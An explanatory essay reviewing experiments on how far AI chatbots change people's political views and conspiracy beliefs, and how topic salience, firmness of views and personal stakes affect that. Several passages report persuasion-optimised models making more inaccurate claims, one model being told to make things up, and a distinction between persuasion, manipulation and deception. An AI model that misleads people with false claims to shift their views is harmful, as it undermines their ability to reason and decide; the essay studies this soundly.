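# How AI persuasion varies with topic salience and stakes, and what persuasion research can show

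## How AI persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, now mostly chatbots, to change what people believe or do. Political scientists and psychologists study it with experiments in which volunteers talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. These chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next words. Further training enables the models to answer questions, follow instructions and hold a conversation.

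Most of these experiments ask about public policy. A volunteer rates how far she agrees with a proposal such as lowering the voting age, discusses it with the chatbot for about ten minutes, and rates her agreement again. The average answer moves, often by around ten points on a 100-point scale. But the volunteer loses nothing if her new view is mistaken, and she may not have thought about the voting age for years. It is still unclear whether such a shift predicts how much the same chatbot could influence her vote, what she does with her savings or her choice of medical treatment.

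Researchers are wary of assuming that persuasion measured in a study carries over to other settings. David Rand, a senior author of two papers on chatbots and political persuasion, reported that about one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents changed how they said they would vote, but added in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google model on policy, finance and health and found that its effects differed by domain. Linch (2026) goes further in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, arguing that the laboratory results probably do not hold outside the lab.

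### One experiment, step by step

Most research groups use much the same basic design. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to compare chatbots with several kinds of human persuader, over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The persuadee (the participant whose attitude someone is trying to change) reads one of ten statements about British policy. She answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and the mean of her answers is her starting attitude. Software then randomly assigns her a partner, which may be an AI instructed to persuade her, a human with the same task or, in the control group, ChatGPT-4o chatting about a neutral, non-political topic. She is not told whether her partner is a human or an AI. They talk for two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from her and one reply. The median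 persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards she answers the same three questions.

Some invented numbers show what happens next. Suppose the people who talk to the persuasive AI start at an average of 40 and end at 55, while the control group starts at 40 and ends at 42. The persuasive effect is the first change minus the second:

(55 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 13 percentage points (pp)

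A percentage point is one unit on the 0–100 scale. Persuadees were assigned partners at random, so the two groups should differ at the outset only by chance, and the persuasive conversation is the most likely cause of any gap that appears afterward. In practice, the researchers estimate this gap with a regression instead of simple subtraction. The regression predicts the second rating from the first rating, the issue, the number of conversations the persuadee has already had and her assigned group. It also accounts for some persuaders being better than others and for some persuadees taking part several times.

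Persuasion studies need a control group because people's ratings drift between measurements even when nobody tries to persuade them. The problem is worst when researchers admit only people with extreme views, since some of them will have given an unusually high rating that day and would give a lower one next time anyway (regression to the mean). *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) recruited people who rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100. Control participants chatted with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points among participants whose AI argued against the theory, so drift accounts for little of the larger fall.

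What a measured effect means also depends on what the control group received. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group a set of information cards that favoured one side, instead of a chat, so their experiment measures a chatbot's effect relative to slanted reading. Hackenburg and colleagues used a different baseline, so the two sets of effects are not directly comparable.

An average effect doesn't show how many people moved or how far. An effect of 13 percentage points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved 52 points and the rest didn't move. The average also doesn't show how many people changed sides. In the experiment on conspiracy theories, belief fell by 14.6 points on average, and 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the midpoint finished on the "false" side. With a different spread of starting views, that share could have been much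 smaller or larger for the same average fall.

### Chatbots against people

Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to give the human persuaders a chance against AI. They recruited ordinary workers from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and kept roughly the top tenth. They hired elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research each and offered a top prize of £1,000. They also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

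| Persuaders | Number | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved attitudes by roughly 13 to 14 percentage points relative to the control chat, depending on which studies one pools. The gap was wider among people who knew less about the issue or initially leaned against the stance, and it also appeared in small donations of real money. Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared when the team surveyed people again months later.

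Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed them their old transcripts, how far each conversation had shifted the persuadee, and what the AI would have written at any point. The 4.1 pp in the table's coaching row is how far they trailed the AI in that second study. By the same within-study comparison, they had trailed by 6.0 pp before coaching, not 4.6. The direct estimate of the gain from coaching is 1.0 pp (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may have had no effect.

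The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to about 55 words per reply and added a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead dropped from 4.1 percentage points to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the restricted AI had just as many turns, so longer conversations do not explain the unrestricted AI's lead.

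This result is striking, but it partly reflects the limits of typing. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not start a message while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans. At an ordinary speaking rate of around 150 words a minute, the debaters could have said nearly 240 words in their 95 seconds. Debating in person is different from debating by keyboard, and the experiment did not test how persuasive champion debaters are in person.

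### Claim density

Speed and length could matter for many reasons, but Hackenburg and colleagues favour claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. They counted claims with an automated procedure that extracts each factual claim from the persuader's messages and checks it by web search. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Persuadees noticed a corresponding difference. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much.

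Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because averaging within each group removes most of the differences in how easily individuals are persuaded. Slowing the AI also reduced both how much it wrote and how many claims it made, so the effects of speed, length and claims are hard to separate. When the researchers entered claims and words in the same model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which is some evidence that length alone doesn't explain the result. The data don't show whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims raise the chance of including the argument that works for a particular person, or whether people just take a long list as a sign of a good case.

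The idea came from an earlier and much larger experiment. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for 707 stances on British politics. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. They compared ways of making an AI more persuasive, rather than comparing AI with humans.

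Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, equal in scale and released some months apart, differed by 3.5 pp. The researchers also built a scoring model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at every turn, and sent only the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 pp to a baseline of 7.3 pp for the open-source models in the study, but only about 0.6 pp for commercial models, which their developers had already post-trained heavily.

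Hackenburg and colleagues also tested prompting by randomly giving the models one of eight sets of instructions, which included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and drawing out the person's views before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It produced an effect of 10.6 percentage points, 27% larger than the 8.3 points from an instruction that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the person's views first were both less effective than that basic instruction.

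Personalization, the thing that many people fear most, made little difference. The researchers tried giving the model the persuadee's own explanation of her view, and they tried training on data that included her age, gender, party and ideology. On average personalization added 0.4 pp, and no version added more than 1 pp. (Even the unpersonalized chatbot was reading and answering what the persuadee typed, so the comparison concerns extra information about her, not tailoring of every kind.)

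The prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 pp per additional claim. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be weak or nearly perfect. At that rate, the slowed AI in the 2026 experiment, which went from 37 claims to 12, should have lost 7.5 pp, but it lost 4.2 pp. This comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that later claims add less persuasion than earlier ones.

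Costello and colleagues give the best reason to be careful here. When they told their AI to persuade people out of conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoned argument, the fall in belief shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8, so facts mattered a great deal. But when they told it to be brief, it made about a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2), and belief fell by 13.8 points, if anything slightly more than without that instruction. The study had a good chance of detecting only large differences, of 6 or 7 points. Still, the estimated difference ranged from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 7, which excludes the 2.6-point loss implied by a rate of 0.30 points per claim. Perhaps an AI that has to be brief drops its weakest claims first. Conspiracy theories are also unusual because a few well-chosen facts can undo the particular reasons a believer has given,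 whereas a view on taxation seldom depends on anything so specific.

The number of claims a chatbot makes per message depends on the model as well as the instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that reused the persuasion prompt from the *Science* study and 60 of its issues. The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, against 0.70 in the earlier study. A newer model is the most likely explanation, although nobody ran the two side by side. If so, effect sizes from 2025 were measured on models that make fewer claims per message than the ones people use now.

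### The cost in accuracy

When the models made more claims, a larger share of them were wrong. Across the whole *Science* study, an automated checker, which the team compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Selecting replies for persuasiveness also lowered accuracy, by about 2 percentage points among the open-source models.

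The evidence does not support the idea that falsehoods persuade better than accurate claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that errors may increase because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using doubtful ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The comparison across all conditions provides better evidence, since the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the 2026 experiment, too, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and persuadees showed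 little sign of telling them apart.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

These effect sizes don't show whether people had good reason to change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. They distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They define deception as manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. (Linch uses "persuasion" even more loosely, for a family of abilities that includes relationship-building, capturing attention and, explicitly, deception.) The standard experiment records only the change in attitude, so a participant who moves 13 points because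 of a sound statistic produces the same result as one who moves 13 points because of an invented one. Researchers have to examine the transcripts separately to tell the two apart, and even then a false claim is not necessarily deception, since the model may have produced it without aiming to mislead anyone.

### Salience, stakes and verifiability

People who doubt that a result about policy opinions will carry over to real decisions often say that real decisions "matter more". That phrase covers at least three properties, and a decision can have one without the others.

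Topic salience is how prominent a topic is in public debate and in a person's own mind before the persuasion begins. The claim that immigration will leave the country more united in thirty years is about a salient topic, because newspapers cover immigration heavily and most adults already have something to say about it. But a person who gives the wrong answer about this claim in a survey faces no consequences, and no check she could do today would show that the claim is false.

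Stakes are what a person stands to lose by making the wrong decision. Suppose an employer asks a worker to choose between two obscure pension funds. A large part of her retirement income may depend on the choice, even though it isn't in the news and she had never thought about it before the form arrived. If a chatbot assures her that the first fund will do better over thirty years, she has no way to check that claim. Stakes depend on the decision rather than the subject, so an experiment about pensions, a high-stakes domain, has low stakes for a participant who can lose only a few pence.

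Verifiability is how likely a check that a person can practically make is to reveal whether a claim is false. For example, anyone with a map can check in a minute whether the Danube flows through four capital cities. Few people have a view on this beforehand, and few would lose anything by getting it wrong, except in a quiz with a cash prize.

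## Topic salience and firmly held views

The idea that AI is less persuasive on prominent topics has some merit, but prominence usually comes with other things that could make people harder to persuade, and experiments seldom separate them. People who expect chatbots to be less persuasive outside experiments often point to the choice of topics. They argue that voters have heard about presidential candidates for years, whereas few people have a settled opinion on the policy proposals that researchers tend to pick. They therefore expect AI persuasion to work on obscure subjects and mostly fail on prominent ones.

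### What salience is

Topic salience, a topic's prominence in public debate and in a person's own mind, is easy to confuse with attitude strength, which is how firmly someone holds a view, and so how much the view resists change. Interest rates show the difference. Central banks' decisions lead the news several times a year, and people with mortgages follow them closely, but many of those people have no view on whether the bank was right to raise rates last month. The topic is salient to them, yet a chatbot that argued for lower rates would meet no existing opinion. The opposite case is a birdwatcher who has spent ten years trying to stop the council from draining a marsh. Her view is very firm, and hardly anyone else has heard of the marsh. (It is prominent in her own mind, of course, so the two halves of the definition can come apart too.)

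Personal importance, prior knowledge and partisanship are also distinct from topic salience and from how firmly someone holds a view. Someone can care a great deal about climate change without knowing whether she prefers a carbon tax or subsidies. A tax accountant can know inheritance tax well and be undecided about whether it should exist. A loyal party voter can firmly oppose a trade agreement because her party does, without having read anything about it.

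These properties tend to occur together. News coverage gives people information, and parties take sides on whatever is in the news. So if a chatbot moves people less on a prominent topic, prominence is only one of the possible causes.

Attitude strength is partly defined by resistance to change. If researchers call a view strong because it didn't move, they can't use it as evidence that strong views don't move. They need to measure strength before the persuasion attempt, for instance by asking people how certain they are, or by asking the same question twice, a month apart, and checking whether the answers match.

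### Why a firm view moves less

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives a simple account of why firmness matters. Suppose a person treats her opinion as an estimate on the 0–100 scale with some uncertainty around it, and treats the chatbot's case as a second, independent estimate. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, she should end up at a weighted average of the two. The weights are their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Her opinion then changes by

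shift = (message − prior) × message precision / (prior precision + message precision)

A person whose view is at 40 reads a message that makes a case for 80, and the message has a standard deviation of 30. If she is fairly sure of her view, with a standard deviation of 10, her prior precision is 1/100 and the message's precision is 1/900. The message gets a tenth of the weight, so she moves 40 × 0.1 = 4 points. If her own standard deviation is 30, her view and the message get equal weight, and she moves 40 × 0.5 = 20 points, five times as far.

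Under the same formula, earlier exposure to a subject could also make people harder to move. Suppose the unsure person hears nine other messages of the same quality before she meets the chatbot, some on each side, and they leave her at 40. Her precision is now 10/900, which means a standard deviation of about 9.5. The chatbot's message now moves her 3.6 points instead of 20 because she has more information to weigh it against, not because she has become stubborn or partisan.

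How far people move also depends on how close they already are to the message's position and how much they trust its source. An equally unsure person who starts at 70 moves only 5 points, because she was already close to what the message recommends. Someone who doubts that chatbots are reliable might give the message a standard deviation of 60 rather than 30, and then the unsure person who starts at 40 moves 8 points.

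The formula has no term for salience, but salience can still matter by giving people information, changing where they start, or changing how far they trust the persuader. It could also matter in ways the formula leaves out, such as making counterarguments come to mind faster. The formula simplifies in other ways too, because agreement with a policy isn't really an estimate of a quantity, and people sometimes reject a message because they dislike its conclusion. But it does separate firmness, distance and trust, which the phrase "people have made up their minds" lumps together.

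### Three elections and a ballot measure

The best-known test of AI persuasion on prominent topics is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelics.

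In the election experiments, participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100 and named the policy issue that mattered most to them. In the US, a randomly chosen group instead named a personal quality, such as trustworthiness. Participants then discussed that issue or quality for three rounds with an AI that argued for one of the candidates, and rated their preference again. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

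| Contest and group | People | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Pro-Trump AI against pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | Pro-Poilievre AI against pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | Pro-Nawrocki AI against pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Psychedelics, no extreme view | 193 | "Yes" AI against "no" AI | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
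| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | "Yes" AI against control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | "No" AI against control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The Canadian and Polish figures cover only the people who talked to an AI with the standard instructions, 766 in Canada and 523 in Poland. The other participants talked to an AI with different instructions, such as to avoid facts and evidence.

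Most rows in the table compare two AIs that argued for opposite sides, so they overstate what either AI did alone. In Canada, the pro-Carney AI moved people 4.6 points toward Carney, and the pro-Poilievre AI moved them 5.2 points toward Poilievre. In Poland, each AI moved people by about 5.2 points. The 13 or 14 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found on policy questions should therefore be compared with about 5 points, not 10. Even that comparison is loose, because it uses simple before-and-after changes and a different kind of question.

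### Is salience the reason?

Salience seems to explain the differences between contests. The AI persuaded voters least in the American presidential race, which almost everyone was following, and most on a state measure about psychedelics. One anonymous referee drew the same conclusion in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, noting "larger effects on lower-salience topics".

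Lin and colleagues disagree, and in their replies to the referees they describe the Canadian and Polish contests as high-salience national elections too. Yet the AI had more than three times as much effect there as in the US. They suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that further facts made little difference.

The data rule out some other explanations. Americans aren't harder to persuade in general, since the largest effects came from Massachusetts. The date doesn't explain much either, because the psychedelics experiment took place in the week before the same November election. The American participants also didn't put less effort into their conversations, as their first messages averaged about 32 words, compared with 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland.

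The Polish data count against the possibility, raised by a referee, that a two-party system makes voters harder to persuade. Lin and colleagues also asked Polish participants how they would vote in a runoff between the two leading candidates. The AIs raised the shares of the candidates they argued for by 11.4 and 13.3 percentage points in that two-way choice, compared with 9.5 and 6.3 in the crowded first round.

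Some of the difference could be due to the AI system, since the American experiment used an earlier setup. But effects did not differ reliably between the models tested in Canada and Poland, and removing the detailed persuasion instructions in Poland made no clear difference.

The subject of the conversation explains a little more of the difference between the US and the other two countries. In the US, conversations about policy had more effect than conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. If those two groups were about equal in size, the regression implies a gap between the opposing AIs of roughly 3.8 points for policy and 2 for personal qualities. Canadians and Poles discussed only policy, so the fair comparison is nearer to 3.8 points in the US and 10 in Canada and Poland, which is still a big difference.

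Partisanship is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the American experiment, the statistical model accounted for 94% of the variation in people's final ratings, mainly because those ratings were so close to their first ones. In Canada and Poland the figure was 79%. American views may have been firmer, but the figure also rises when people's first ratings are further apart, and American voters started very far apart. By contrast, voters get less help from party labels on a ballot measure about psychedelics.

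The effects in the US may also have been smaller partly because polarized voters have less room to move, but that can't be the whole explanation. Someone who already rates Trump at 100 can't go any higher after talking to a pro-Trump AI, and including many such people lowers the average change. However, people who support the other candidate have plenty of room. In Canada and Poland, the AIs raised the share of initial non-supporters who said they would vote for the AI's candidate by around ten percentage points. In the US, vote choice changed by about two points, with no sign of larger changes among the other side's supporters.

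The psychedelics experiment shows why an extreme rating isn't the same as a firm view. Strong opponents and strong supporters started near opposite ends of the scale, so both groups had plenty of room to move. The opponents moved 14.8 points and the supporters 5.6. The intervals are wide, and perhaps the case for legalization was better, but extremity alone would not have predicted the difference.

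That leaves prior exposure, which I think fits best of the explanations on offer.

Trump was running for president for the third time in 2024, whereas Carney had become Canada's prime minister only weeks before the vote. People's views shifted in the Canadian election, which was prominent in the news, but voters had had little time to learn about Carney and form a view of him.

The experiments that restricted the AI's use of facts also suggest that prior exposure matters. When the researchers told the AI not to use facts and evidence, the gap between the opposing AIs fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. If the AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, it should have less effect on people who have already heard them. Exploratory analyses also found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics. But the researchers didn't measure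 how much each participant had already heard about the candidates, so prior exposure remains a plausible guess. It is also confounded with partisanship in the one country where the effect was small.

### The earlier dispute over campaigns

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled field experiments on human campaigns and found that campaign contact and advertising had almost no average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. The effects were larger in other contests, such as primaries and ballot measures. One possible explanation is that most voters in a general election choose by party label.

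By contrast, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran randomized survey experiments with advertisements from a presidential campaign and found small effects in nearly every case they tested (*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, 2020).

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Field experiments usually measure opinions during a real campaign, some time after the contact, while survey experiments measure them right after people see the advertisement. If an advertisement has a very small average effect, any difference between contexts will probably be a fraction of a point, which is hard to detect and of little practical importance. Conversations with an AI have larger effects, so differences between contexts can be larger and easier to detect.

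The AI results don't fully fit either side. The contrast between the psychedelics measure and the American presidential race is what one would expect from Kalla and Broockman. But in the Canadian and Polish general elections, the AI moved people by several points, so American presidential races must be resistant for some reason that not all general elections share.

### Immigration, wages and schools

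In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with campaign advertisements on two prominent American policy topics. In August 2025, they randomly assigned 12,988 people to one of two proposals. The AI supported letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges and opposed raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

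On immigration, conversations with the AI raised the share of people supporting the proposal by 20.3 percentage points relative to a placebo video, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second advertisement. On the minimum wage, the AI moved people toward opposition by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement.

The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable than the one on immigration. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers took an estimate of the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. With the unadjusted estimate of 9.7 points, the AI's lead would have been 3.9 points instead of 7.7.

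The paper covers seven models, but this experiment tested only four of them. A further experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 without an advertisement for comparison. The claim that current models beat campaign advertising therefore rests on one direct comparison, on one side of one issue. The advertisement was also much shorter than a typical conversation, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words, so the result is better evidence about how the two formats compare as campaigns would use them than about which makes the better argument.

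People moved more on a proposal about college tuition for illegal immigrants than on the minimum wage, whichever persuader they met. Immigration is at least as prominent as the minimum wage in American politics, so this result fits poorly with the idea that people are harder to persuade on salient topics. But someone can have strong opinions about the border without ever having thought about tuition fees. The persuaders also argued in different political directions in the two experiments. Both experiments counted only people who crossed into support or opposition, so the results depend on how many people started close to crossing.

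Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also studied immigration and found much smaller effects. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against people's existing positions on two topics chosen because they were divisive and salient: immigration (1,862 people) and the role of teachers' personal and political views in school classrooms (1,819 people). Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to them, and others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for change. All four approaches shifted views, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message.

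Better models may explain some of the difference between 20 points and 3, but the studies also measured different outcomes. Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up supporting a proposal, whereas a shift in average attitude can be small even when many people cross the midpoint. The questions and participants differed too. Together, the two studies show that "immigration" is too broad a label to predict how far people will move.

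Chen and colleagues also complicate the earlier finding that telling AI to use facts makes it more persuasive. They used the information prompt from the *Science* study and found no overall advantage. On immigration, the effect was 19.6 points with the prompt and 21.0 with a plain instruction to persuade. For GPT-4.1, the information prompt lowered the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 across the two issues. Facts may help less on prominent topics because people have already heard the main ones, but that can't explain why the prompt made only GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

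### Where AI's lead over people is largest

In a contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the stance being argued. The lead was 8.7 percentage points at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

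These figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, not AI's total effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI moves people by 14 points regardless of their knowledge, while humans move less knowledgeable people by 7 points and more knowledgeable people by 8.6. AI's lead would shrink with knowledge exactly as it did in the experiment, even though knowledge gave no protection against AI. Testing whether informed people resist AI requires comparing AI with the control group at each level of knowledge.

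Prior attitude here also means how far someone agreed with the stance, not how firmly they held their view. People who already agree have less room to move, and this ceiling reduces a large effect more than a small one. Hackenburg and colleagues say this may explain part of the difference. The initial opponents are more informative because they had room to move and an opposing view to give up. Of those who talked to the AI, 48% ended up supporting the stance, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

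AI's lead also varied by issue, from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies, but this doesn't show that salience matters. The elite debaters had picked the issues based on how well they thought they could argue them, and ten issues are too few to separate the effect of salience from that of other differences between the policies.

### Firm beliefs that move anyway

Conspiracy theories are the hard case for anyone who thinks that firm views barely move. Believers often hold them for years and have heard plenty of people tell them they are wrong. Yet Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that short conversations with a chatbot substantially reduced belief, including among people who seemed entrenched. In their later experiment, *Just the Facts*, belief fell by about 13 points more than in the control group. That is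 more than either AI managed in any of the three elections. (AI can promote conspiracy beliefs as well.)

This may be because a strong belief is not necessarily a firm one. A person who rates a theory at 90 out of 100 may be giving her honest impression of a few videos and may never have seen a detailed reply to them. In Bayesian terms, her estimate would then be high but imprecise.

Another explanation is that the chatbot discredits the evidence someone already has. The formula doesn't describe this, because it treats the message as new evidence to average with the old. A view that resists new arguments can still change a lot if it rests on one piece of evidence that turns out to be wrong. Suppose someone's background view of a theory is 20, with a standard deviation of 30, and she then sees a photograph that points to 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Her belief becomes 84, with a standard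 deviation of about 13. An ordinary counterargument that points to 0, with a standard deviation of 30, lowers her belief by 14 points. If the chatbot instead shows her that the photograph is a fake, she has no reason to stay above 20, and her belief falls by 64 points.

This would help explain why conspiracy beliefs can shift more than preferences between presidential candidates. A preference for Trump or Harris usually rests on many reasons, along with party loyalty, and refuting one reason doesn't refute the others.

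In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion on conspiracy theories about two highly salient recent events, when there was much less evidence to refute the theories with. They recruited 472 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 3 to 11 days after the event, and 1,042 who held such views about the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, 6 to 8 days after. Participants described their theory in their own words and then either discussed it with an AI that tried to reduce their belief, read a list of the available facts, or chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

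The conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, relative to the unrelated chat. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so the list itself had an effect of only a point or so. Showing people the facts was evidently not enough, though a conversation also takes more time and attention than a list.

These falls are roughly half the size of the one in *Just the Facts*, but the AI also had weaker material. Almost nothing had come out about the man who shot at Trump, and the AI relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It spent more time urging caution when little is known, asking people questions, and pointing them to credible sources. However, beliefs only a few days old ought to be easier to change than beliefs people have held for decades. On the Bayesian account,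 these two differences could have opposite effects, so we can't infer from the smaller falls whether salience made people harder to persuade, easier to persuade, or neither.

The Kirk case is a partial check, since more was publicly known about the killer and the AI went back to arguing much as it did about older theories. The effect was barely larger. This evidence is weak because the experiments involved different participants and events and were a year apart, but it suggests that the supply of facts isn't the only limit on the effect.

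Republicans believed the theories more strongly at the start, but there was no reliable evidence that the conversations worked better for one party than the other. In the Trump experiment, initial belief made no detectable difference to how much people's belief fell. In the Kirk experiment, belief fell more among people who started higher, by about 1.6 extra points for every 10 points of initial belief. Strong believers have more room to fall, which would produce that pattern.

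The conversations may have changed how people thought about later events, but the evidence is mixed. When a gunman appeared on Trump's property two months after the first attempt, people who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. In the Kirk experiment, people who had talked to the debunking AI were no less likely than other participants to hold conspiratorial beliefs about a later mass shooting and arson attack at a Michigan church. Their general belief in conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower, though the interval only just excluded zero.

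### What it would take to test salience

None of these experiments randomizes salience. Lin and colleagues compared contests that differed in country, candidates and much else, and they let participants choose the issue that mattered most to them. Because nearly everyone discussed something personally important, the experiments can't show what would have happened on a subject people cared less about. A referee suggested assigning the issue at random. The researchers agreed it was worth doing and thought the effects might be larger.

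Chen and colleagues assigned the issue at random, so the people who discussed immigration were much like those who discussed the minimum wage. But the topics themselves could still differ in ways other than prominence. With hundreds of topics, researchers could measure the prominence of each and test whether it predicted the size of the effect after controlling for knowledge, certainty and partisanship. Even then, whatever made a topic prominent might also affect how easily people are persuaded about it.

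A cleaner experiment would change the prominence of a single topic. For a month, researchers could send some participants balanced news articles about an obscure ballot measure, send others equally frequent notices that mention the measure but not its merits, and send a control group nothing. The articles and the notices would both make the measure more prominent, but only the articles would leave people better informed. If a chatbot then persuaded the article group less than the control group, but persuaded the notice group as much as the control group, the protection would come from information and not from salience.

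## Personal stakes and the step from opinion to action

Personal stakes are what a person stands to lose by being wrong about a topic. They can be zero even when the topic is grave and the person knows it well and cares about it. Someone might follow the debate over nuclear weapons for years and then change her mind after ten minutes with a chatbot. If her new opinion is mistaken, her own life goes on as before.

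A voter's choice also puts little of her own money at risk, because one vote is very unlikely to decide an election. If the wrong government would cost her £5,000 and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, her expected loss from voting the wrong way is half a penny. She may still care deeply about voting well, out of duty or for other people's sake. But a chatbot can change her vote without overcoming the caution she would show before lending someone £5,000.

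An experiment that measures actions instead of opinions comes closer to real life, but it doesn't necessarily raise the participants' personal stakes. Signing a petition takes a minute and may bring unwanted emails, whether the petition is wise or foolish. If it is foolish, the harm falls mostly on other people.

### When checking pays

Stakes ought to matter because checking takes effort, and people have more reason to make the effort when they could lose more. Suppose someone will follow a piece of advice unless she checks it and finds that it is wrong. Checking pays when

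p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is what she would lose by following wrong advice, and c is what she would give up to check, including her time. The left side is the average loss that a check would prevent.

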